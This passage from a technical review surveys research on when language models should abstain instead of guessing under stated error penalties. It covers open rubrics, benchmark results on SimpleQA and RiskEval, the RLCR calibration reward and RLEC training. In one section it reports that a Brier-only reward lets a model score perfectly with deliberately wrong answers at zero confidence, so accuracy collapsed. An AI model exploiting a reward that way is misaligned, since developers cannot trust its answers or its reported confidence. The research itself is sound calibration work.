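Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each error penalty. Stating the penalty in the prompt would take much less compute. In some experiments, existing models partly adjusted their abstentions to a stated penalty or threshold, but in others they barely responded to it.

### Open rubrics

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose an "open rubric", a scoring rule printed beside each test question. An error penalty would discourage guessing, but a model can't set the right level of caution without being given the size of the penalty. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. The group, mostly at OpenAI, first circulated the idea in September 2025.

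One way to word the rule is to state the error penalty λ. A sample prompt for λ = 1 also includes an instruction to abstain if the answer is less than 50% likely to be correct. Another way is to offer a reward for abstaining: a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t. If the model's answer has probability q of being correct, answering earns q on average, so the model should answer when q is above t.

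The two wordings are equivalent. If we subtract t from each score in the reward version and divide by 1 − t, a right answer still scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), which is −λ. At t = 0.75, for example, scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. This rescaling can't change which choice is best or which of two models scores higher. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward wording because it makes the threshold easy to see. If abstaining earns 75% credit, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

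An open rubric can also make a cautious model guess. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5 mini normally abstained on 63.2% and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. An older model, o4-mini, almost never abstained and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so its accuracy was higher. When the prompt said that only right answers earned credit, GPT-5 mini abstained on 1.5% of the questions and overtook o4-mini, by 21.8% to 20.2%. Per 100 questions, the extra guesses added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones, so GPT-5 mini's usual caution gives a higher score if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.1.

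### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used the reward wording with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 (penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9). They also tested each model with a consistency check. In this check, the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. Their average scores at λ = 1 were as follows:

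| Model | No rule, no check | No rule, with check | Rule stated, no check | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule raised every model's score by 0.03 to 0.20. But a check that compared two answers, without a stated rule, worked better than stating the rule alone for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and about equally well for the other two models.

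At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A score falls below zero exactly when accuracy on answered questions is below t. At t = 0.75, fewer than three quarters of each model's answers were right, although the rule was to answer only with at least a 75% chance of being right. Without any rule, Gemini 3 Pro got about 71% right and 28% wrong, which would score about −0.13 at λ = 3. Abstaining on a small share of the questions it got wrong would have brought that score above zero.

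Kalai and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to show how scoring affects the adoption of methods that reduce errors. Under plain accuracy with no stated rule, the consistency check lowered all four models' scores, with Grok 4 falling from 49% to 36%. Under an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. The result for a penalty of 0 is weaker evidence, because they replaced the check in that case with a step that picks the better of the two answers. They concede that users rarely state a threshold, so a model that does well on open rubrics could still behave badly in ordinary use.

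### Penalties that changed almost nothing

Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The prompt always offered "I don't know" as a reply. In four of the five conditions it also stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 and told the model to maximize its expected score.

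No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical questions in any condition, for a total of about 70,000 answers. Between 6% and 36% of each model's answers were wrong. At λ = 25, even a model with a 6% error rate loses about half a point per question (0.94 − 25 × 0.06 = −0.56), so it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Abstentions were almost as rare on GSM8K. On one problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the wording was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong number.

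The models abstained more often on GPQA. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose the most, from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% at λ = 100, while DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 11%. These rates are still low for a threshold of 99% on a test where the models' accuracy ranged from 24% to 74%.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models to state their confidence. They used a test called RiskEval to give ten models questions from GSM8K, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert questions, with penalties of up to 100 for wrong answers. The models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is correct because a penalty doesn't affect the chance of being right, but they should have answered less often. On HLE at penalties of 10 and above, DeepSeek V3.2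 in its thinking mode made the choice implied by its stated confidence on only 12% of the questions.

Wang and colleagues used each model's stated confidence to calculate how it would have scored if software had withheld every answer with a confidence below λ/(1 + λ). The table shows scores for six of the ten models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are divided by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable, and a model that always abstains scores 0.

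| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3 Next (thinking) | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Across all ten models, the cutoff recovered between 0.31 and 0.69, but no model reached zero. GPT-5 nano came closest, presumably because its confidence was usually far below the cutoff of at least 91%, so the software withheld nearly all its answers. Qwen3 Next was so overconfident that many wrong answers passed. On these questions, the external threshold prevented most of the losses, but the answers it let through still lost more than they gained. On GPQA, where the models were better calibrated, it brought three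 of them just above zero at the same penalties. On GSM8K, where errors were rare, it made little difference.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

A model that ignores a stated penalty may be unable to use its confidence when deciding whether to answer, or it may use its confidence but apply the wrong threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the second explanation in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They recorded the probability a model gave to its chosen option, corrected using a separate calibration set, and then asked the same questions again with a fifth option for abstaining.

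GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, although the prompt stated no threshold. The prompt probably raised this figure by warning, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option and by adding "It's better to be safe than sorry." By abstaining, GPT-4o avoided about 23 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost about 34 right ones, which improves its score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the credit for a right one.

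To test for a causal link, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They calculated the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions when its activations were unaltered. The strongest shift toward high confidence lowered this to 7.0%, and the strongest toward low confidence raised it to 66.5%.

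This is good evidence that something closely related to confidence controls abstention, but the intervention may not have isolated confidence itself. Kumaran and colleagues chose the contrasting questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstain option, so the difference they added may include a direct tendency to abstain. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to shifts in confidence, but their measure of those shifts also includes the probability of the abstain option, which is very close to the behavior they want to explain.

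Their last experiment stated the threshold as a percentage. The prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently, answer if the rating was above t, and otherwise choose the fifth option, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. GPT-4o abstained more as t rose from 0% to 100%, but it was much more cautious than the prompt required. In the model that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to its choices, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain when

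t = 1.80c − 97.6,

with both t and the confidence c in percent. Solving for c, a stated threshold of 50% worked like one of about 82%, and a stated threshold of 75% worked like one of about 96%. The change from answering to abstaining was also gradual, so these are midpoints and not sharp cutoffs.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a multiplier of 1 instead of 1.80, and nothing to subtract. The multiplier was 1.05 for DeepSeek, 1.49 for Qwen and 0.66 for Gemma. The same percentage in the prompt can therefore produce different thresholds in different models, and an operator would need a calibration set to measure its effect on a particular model.

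The wording mattered even more for Gemma. With GPT-4o's prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on 34% above that. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used one that made it abstain on all of them. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions when it first had the option. Their results show that several models can apply a stated threshold to their confidence, but the first prompt an operator tries may not work.

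### Rewarding abstention

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried a prompt that encourages the model to abstain. It asks for an answer and the model's confidence in it, lists the points for each outcome, including a positive reward for "I don't know", and adds five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Whenever the model abstains, a second prompt makes it guess, which shows whether it would have been right.

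In the main version of the I-CALM prompt, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4, which implies a threshold of 70%. On PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% and got 53% of those wrong. With the prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. That is a clear improvement, but a model that kept to a 70% threshold would get at most 30% of its answers wrong.

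Zong and colleagues then tried extreme values. The first row below matches their results without the five principles, so they apparently left the principles out here too. The implied thresholds follow from the payoffs.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% | 42% |
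| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% | 45% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% | 43% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% | 29% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini abstain unless it was almost certain, but its behavior hardly changed. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had a large effect, but the model still answered some questions. Abstaining then earned far more than a right answer, so a model that maximized its points would never have answered. GPT-5 mini seems to react to a large reward for abstaining without working out the threshold from the numbers.

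I-CALM also has no consistent advantage over an external threshold. Zong and colleagues compared it with a cutoff on stated confidence, set so that both methods answered the same share of questions. The cutoff left fewer wrong answers for GPT-5 mini (32%, against 36% with I-CALM). The two methods were almost level for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and I-CALM did better for Llama 3 8B (52% wrong, against 57% with the cutoff). They report that I-CALM abstained 28.7% better on average, on a measure that combines withholding wrong answers with keeping right ones, but most of that gain comes from the small Llama model.

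### Why the results differ

The two experiments disagree partly because they measured different things. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, while abstention in RiskEval stayed roughly flat. But these four models, too, scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. In both experiments, models answered far too often when the penalty for errors was high.

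The wording of the threshold explains some of the remaining difference between results. GPT-4o was too cautious when Kumaran and colleagues gave it a percentage, but when Mohamadi and colleagues gave it a penalty for wrong answers, it abstained on at most 21% of the questions in any set, even with a penalty of 100. A model can compare a percentage directly with its confidence, but it has to convert a penalty into a percentage first. The studies also used different questions and offered different alternatives to answering. The first offered advice from an all-knowing model, which is more appealing than the zero points offered in the second.

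RiskEval's prompt also left the conversion to the model, and it asked for "your best answer", which is close to the instruction Kalai and colleagues used to turn abstention off. Wang and colleagues tried a second prompt that told models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, and it made almost no difference. But that prompt still gave no numerical threshold and still asked for a best answer, so the wording could still be the cause.

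In a small side test, Kalai and colleagues worded the same threshold as a reward for abstaining and as a penalty for errors, and found similar performance. They used the reward in their main experiment. The results of Zong and colleagues in I-CALM suggest that a reward works better, but the extreme payoffs they tested imply different thresholds, so the results don't show the effect of wording alone.

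Models abstained more on GPQA than on MedQA or GSM8K, which suggests that difficulty matters too. But it can't be the main explanation, because HLE is harder than any of these and the models in RiskEval still answered nearly all of it. The kind of question may matter more. SimpleQA and PopQA ask for facts that a model either recalls or doesn't, while on a hard science problem a model can reason its way to a definite but wrong answer.

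Grading probably explains less of the low abstention rate. A program that extracts the final answer from a long reply may count a hedged guess as an answer, which would hide some abstentions in RiskEval. But on MedQA, "I don't know" was a fifth answer option, and no model chose it.

The choice of models alone could decide the outcome. When Zong and colleagues only told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the PopQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from March 2026, is the newest model in any of these five sets of experiments, so later models may respond differently. A developer can also train a model to follow stated thresholds, as He and colleagues did, instead of relying on how an existing model responds to a prompt.

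## Training a model to report its confidence and applying the cutoff afterwards

In RiskEval, a software cutoff on stated confidence recovered much of what models lost by ignoring the penalty in their prompt, but overconfidence limited the gain. A developer can train against overconfidence by rewarding the model for stating a confidence that matches its chance of being right. The operator can then apply an external cutoff to that confidence. The best-known method of this kind is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Mohamadi and colleagues compared their specialists with it.

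### The RLCR reward

The model reasons about the question, answers it, considers what could be wrong, and writes a confidence c between 0 and 1. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The reward is that number minus the squared difference between it and c. The squared difference is the Brier score, which comes from a 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts. At c = 0.9, a right answer earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong one earns 0 − 0.81 = −0.81.

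In general, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)², or 2c − c², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has probability q of being right, the average reward is

2cq − c² = q² − (c − q)².

The average score is highest when the reported confidence c equals q, the probability that the answer is right. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. If q is 0.6, reporting 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while reporting 0.9 earns only 0.27. An honest report earns q² on average, which rises with q, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

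That second incentive depends on the point for correctness. With the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with only this reward, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. They also tried doubling the Brier term while keeping the point for correctness. The average reward for an honest report is then q(2q − 1), which is negative when q is below one half. On hard questions, a deliberate mistake with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, which is higher. On the hardest questions in one dataset, accuracy was 10% with the doubled term, 20% with RLCR's reward and 21% with a reward for correctness alone.

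### Calibration and accuracy

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. In a second experiment, they trained it on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

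| Tested on | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Ordinary | 63.0% | 37 | 50% |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 69% |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA | Ordinary | 53.9% | 46 | 50% |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA | RLCR | 56.2% | 21 | 68% |
| Mathematics | Ordinary | 72.9% | 26 | 47% |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 10 | 67% |
| Five other datasets, after mathematics | Ordinary | 52.5% | 49 | 52% |
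| Five other datasets, after mathematics | RLCR | 50.9% | 25 | 60% |

On HotpotQA, the ordinary model was wrong 37% of the time and its calibration error was also 37 points, so it must have reported near certainty about almost everything, and no cutoff on its confidence scores could have helped. RLCR made the scores usable, though the model gave about one fewer right answer per 100 questions. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty only reduced the calibration error from 37 to 34 points.

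The errors of 21 and 25 points on unfamiliar datasets are still large for anyone setting a threshold. If the model is overconfident by that much, answers that pass a 75% cutoff may be right only about half the time.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reran RLCR on three models as a baseline for its own method. Training on mathematics with RLCR roughly halved all three models' calibration error on other subjects. On mathematics, two of the models were 0.6 and 2 points less accurate than with ordinary training, but a version of Llama 8B got 52.1% right instead of 59.5%. RLCR can therefore reduce accuracy much more than it did in the original experiments.

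### One reward for every threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward from the choice between answering and abstaining. They first put the threshold t in the prompt during training, but the model barely responded to it. They then had the model report a confidence c and used software to give the model's answer whenever c was at least t.

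For a single threshold t, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining scores 2t − 1. These are the scores from the reward version of the open rubric (1, 0 and t), doubled and then lowered by 1, so answering is still better than abstaining exactly when q is above t. A developer who doesn't know which threshold operators will choose can average the score over every t from 0 to 1.

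For thresholds from 0 to c, the software gives the answer. This part of the average comes to c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong. For thresholds from c to 1, the software abstains, which contributes

∫ (2t − 1) dt from c to 1 = c − c².

The total is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is

2c·(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − c².

This is the RLCR reward, so the average is highest when c = q. The best confidence to report doesn't depend on which cutoff an operator later picks, so one training run works for all of them.

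The derivation also shows how much a bad estimate lowers the score. If q is 0.6 and the model reports 0.8, the software makes the wrong decision only at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8, where it answers but should have abstained. Averaged over all thresholds, the loss is (0.8 − 0.6)², or 0.04 points.

### Giving some thresholds more weight

A developer who expects operators to use strict thresholds can give those thresholds more weight in the average. Tan and colleagues work out the general case using the more familiar scores of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, the rewards are

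- for a right answer, ∫ w(t) dt from 0 to c;
- for a wrong answer, −∫ w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt from 0 to c.

Reporting q is the best policy for any weights that are positive everywhere. Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives the RLCR reward again. Equal weights give c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which penalizes confident mistakes much more. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. The two derivations weight the thresholds differently because Wu and colleagues' scores stay between −1 and 1, while the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1.

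If the model always learned to report q exactly, the weights wouldn't matter. In practice it makes errors, and the weights determine which errors are penalized most. Putting more weight on low thresholds reduces the penalty for overconfidence, and models trained that way were generally more overconfident in Tan and colleagues' experiments. But equal weights can reduce accuracy. On the easiest problems in one mathematics dataset, a model trained with equal weights had 33% accuracy, compared with 53% for a model trained on correctness alone.

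### A small model against GPT-5

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They also tested a confidence score that the model doesn't have to write. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. When the reward is for correctness, the critic's prediction at the end of a reply estimates q. This score needs no extra training, but the operator has to keep running the critic.

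Their main measure is the signal-to-noise gain. The signal-to-noise ratio is the number of right answers given divided by the number of wrong ones. They total the right answers and the wrong answers over all thresholds from 0 to 1, take the ratio, divide it by the ratio when the model answers everything, and take the logarithm. Since an answer with confidence c passes every threshold up to c, the gain simplifies to

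log (average confidence in right answers / average confidence in wrong answers).

On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, the headline result is 0.806 for the small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. Taken as natural logarithms, these figures mean that the small model was on average 2.2 times as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, and GPT-5 1.2 times. The 0.806 comes from a version that rates each step of a solution and multiplies the ratings. The table shows the version that gives one confidence per answer, which reached 0.802. The last column is calculated from the share of questions on which a 50% cutoff gave the right decision.

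| Test and model | Right if it answers everything | Gain | AUROC | Score at λ = 1 with a 50% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME: GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.207 | 71% | 0.40 |
| BeyondAIME: 4B, ordinary training | 36.1% | 0.101 | 79% | −0.25 |
| BeyondAIME: 4B, stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.802 | 90% | 0.18 |
| BeyondAIME: 4B, critic | 38.7% | 1.202 | 88% | 0.18 |
| SimpleQA: GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.498 | 84% | 0.17 |
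| SimpleQA: 4B, stated confidence | 5.8% | 0.411 | 70% | −0.40 |
| SimpleQA: 4B, critic | 3.1% | 0.211 | 73% | −0.73 |

The small model's confidence was far more informative than GPT-5's on BeyondAIME. The cutoff raised the small model's score from −0.21 to 0.18, while GPT-5's rose only from 0.36 to 0.40. GPT-5 still scored more than twice as high because it solved many more problems. The gain measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a weak model can gain more and still be the worse choice for an operator.

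On SimpleQA's factual questions, GPT-5 led on every measure in the table. Some of the small model's training on mathematics transferred, raising its AUROC from 56% to 70%. But its stated confidence was about 46 points off on average, and with a 50% cutoff it would have done better to abstain on every question. An operator would need a calibration set of factual questions to find a usable cutoff. The critic transferred even less well.

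Wu and colleagues also tried a reward that gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. It raised the gain on BeyondAIME from 0.802 to 1.097 but lowered the AUROC from 90% to 85%, so the gain alone doesn't reliably show how well a score ranks answers.

### Confidence in round numbers

A threshold can be any number, but models mostly use only a few values to state their confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models without calibration training, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "100" on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. No cutoff can separate the right answers in that group from the wrong ones, so an operator should reject them all if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 3.8.

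In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026), nine models answered yes-or-no questions from three datasets. Their stated confidence allowed between 1 and 13 distinct cutoffs, depending on the model and dataset. Recalibration can't add cutoffs, because answers with the same stated confidence all get the same recalibrated value.

Training with RLCR doesn't necessarily spread out a model's confidence values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies before training. Reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model tries, so rare values get little reinforcement even when they would be more accurate. In the paper's experiment with Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced calibration error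 but didn't improve AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that average confidence barely changed in one lightly tuned attempt with a larger model. After more than 400 training steps, it was still between 91% and 93%, although accuracy varied between 69% and 81%.

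Wang, Luo and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. They report better calibration and ranking with five reward methods. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, replace written numbers with two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and use their relative probability as c. This score can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly, without the model first having to generate a better number. Operators need access to the token probabilities to use it.

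### Confidence and commitment

Stated confidence may also measure something other than the chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, without mentioning abstention. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know." Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 16 percentage points of AUROC over 46 comparisons. For calibrated token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

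Even an honest estimate of correctness should predict abstention somewhat better than it predicts correctness. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is low, its confidence will predict abstention almost perfectly, but it can only predict correctness as well as the model's knowledge allows. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 64%, but its median AUROC for correctness was 49%, no better than chance.

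This is fairly strong evidence that stated confidence partly reflects a tendency to stand by an answer largely regardless of its accuracy. A cutoff on that confidence would partly repeat the model's own decision about whether to answer. However, the test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about correctness, which is doubtful for reasoning models. Kumaran's models also had no calibration training like RLCR, which should weaken the effect because it rewards confidence only for matching correctness.

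### Questions with a false premise

Someone who asks when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize should be told that he won only one. A model can still assign high confidence to its answer, because that confidence is about which year to give, not whether the question makes sense.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on real questions from Reddit, half of which were based on a false premise. Confidence based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 49% to 58% for telling the two kinds of question apart, which is close to guessing. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave an AUROC of 64% to 67% for four of them and 43% for the fifth. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations scored 69% to 73%.

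Telling a model to check premises in its replies is not enough either, because the model then disputed 57% of the sound premises. Wagner instead sets two thresholds, one for whether the question has an answer and one for whether the model's answer is right. With the same limits on both kinds of error, the two thresholds kept 75% of an 8-billion-parameter model's right answers on a different dataset, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because the unanswerable questions in that dataset are easy to recognize from their wording alone.

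Wagner didn't test models trained with RLCR. But the mathematics problems in Wu and colleagues' training set all have right answers, so training on them gives a model no practice in identifying unanswerable questions.

### Other scores for the cutoff

An external threshold also works with scores that need no special training. The easiest to compute is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, if the operator can see it. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues found that this probability separated the ordinary model's right and wrong answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence separated its own, with an AUROC of 72% against 69%. The probability's calibration error was 36 points, so the operator would have to set the cutoff using a calibration set. On mathematics its AUROC was only 52%. A reasoning model's final answer usually repeats what its reasoning has already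 concluded, so the probability is high whether or not the reasoning was sound. Kumaran similarly found that token probabilities were the better guide to correctness in models that answered directly, but that stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons with reasoning models.

P(True) takes one more short query, in which the software shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true". This gives a more finely graded score than a written percentage, but it doesn't solve the problem of false premises, where Wagner measured an AUROC of 54% to 58%.

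Agreement between samples can be measured without access to probabilities, but the model has to answer each question several times. It was the best-performing score for the original model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison with TruthRL. However, the share of samples that agree can take only a few values. Sun and colleagues got finer steps by rewording each question ten ways and training a small statistical model to combine the stated confidences. This often allowed more than 100 cutoffs, but it didn't always improve how cases were ranked. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking improved considerably on a test of logical inference but got worse on biomedical questions.

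## RLEC and refusal tokens: training one model to accept different thresholds

A model's stated confidence controls abstention only if software outside the model compares it with a cutoff. Writing the threshold in the prompt would be simpler, if a developer could train the model to follow it. Wu and colleagues tried this before they turned to stated confidence. For each mathematics problem, they drew a random threshold t between 0 and 1 and put it in the prompt with the matching penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t).

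Wu and colleagues' model gave fewer wrong answers as training went on, but it abstained about equally often at every threshold t. At t = 0, where a guess can't lose points, it still declined problems and often got fewer right than a model trained only for correctness. At t = 1, where it should have answered only if certain, it still gave wrong answers. They attributed this to the noise that constantly changing thresholds add to training.

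He and colleagues later traced the failure more specifically to a routine step in the training algorithm that erases the size of the penalty. Their method, RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets), omits that step and produced a single model that abstains more when the prompt states a higher threshold.

### How the penalty disappeared

Wu and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Like Reinforced Hesitation, GRPO compares each reply's reward with the average for a group of replies to the same question. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread. The result determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that reply.

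Suppose a group has four wrong replies and four abstentions. At t = 0.5, a wrong reply earns −1 and an abstention earns 0. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 for each wrong reply and +1 for each abstention. At t = 0.9, a wrong reply earns −9. The average is now −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the normalized values are again −1 and +1, and the group trains the model toward abstaining no more strongly than before, even though the penalty is nine times as large.

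This happens in every group with only two different rewards, because the result then depends only on how many replies earned each one. Even at t = 0.01, where a wrong answer loses about 0.01 points, the division turns that loss into −1. This may be why the model Wu and colleagues trained abstained too often at low thresholds.

Groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions do keep some information about t. In a group with four right answers, three wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention gets −0.13 at t = 0.5 and +0.60 at t = 0.9, so training discourages it at the lower threshold and encourages it at the higher one. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training, while groups with a single outcome, which have no effect on training, came to dominate.

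With the division put back into RLEC, the abstention rates at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 became nearly identical again. This is good evidence that the division alone can cause the failure. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 replies didn't fix the original method, even on mathematics problems, where more of the groups contained all three outcomes.

The division could also weaken training with a fixed penalty. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL, which uses GRPO, with different rewards for abstaining and found that its coverage barely changed, although Wei and colleagues had seen a clear change in their own experiments.

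### Three changes to the training

RLEC subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example, wrong replies then get −0.5 at t = 0.5 and −4.5 at t = 0.9, so the push toward abstaining is nine times as strong at the higher threshold.

Without the division, questions with high thresholds can dominate the updates and make training unstable, because the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards by (1 − t)^b, where b sets how much the rewards shrink at high thresholds. A right answer then earns (1 − t)^b, a wrong one earns −t(1 − t)^(b−1), and abstaining still earns 0.

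This scaling doesn't change when the model should answer, because it multiplies all three rewards at a given threshold by the same positive number. After scaling, answering earns (1 − t)^(b−1) · (q − t) on average, which for every value of b is above zero exactly when q is above t.

The choice of b affects how strongly training responds to the threshold. The table continues the example of four wrong replies and four abstentions.

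| Method | Wrong / abstain at t = 0.5 | Wrong / abstain at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| With division (GRPO) | −1 / +1 | −1 / +1 |
| Without division, b = 0 | −0.5 / +0.5 | −4.5 / +4.5 |
| Without division, b = 1 | −0.25 / +0.25 | −0.45 / +0.45 |

With b fixed at 0, the model learned early to distinguish thresholds, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 1, training was steadier, but the model abstained about equally often at every threshold. With b at 0.5, the model began to distinguish thresholds only after about 400 training steps. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1, so the model gets a strong signal at the start and more stable training at the end.

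The evidence for this schedule is weaker than the evidence against the division. In the final tests, models trained with b fixed at 0 or 0.5 scored slightly higher across thresholds than the model trained with the schedule. He and colleagues preferred the schedule because its model got more answers right when it had to answer every question. Its lead was less than half a percentage point overall, and they trained each version only once.

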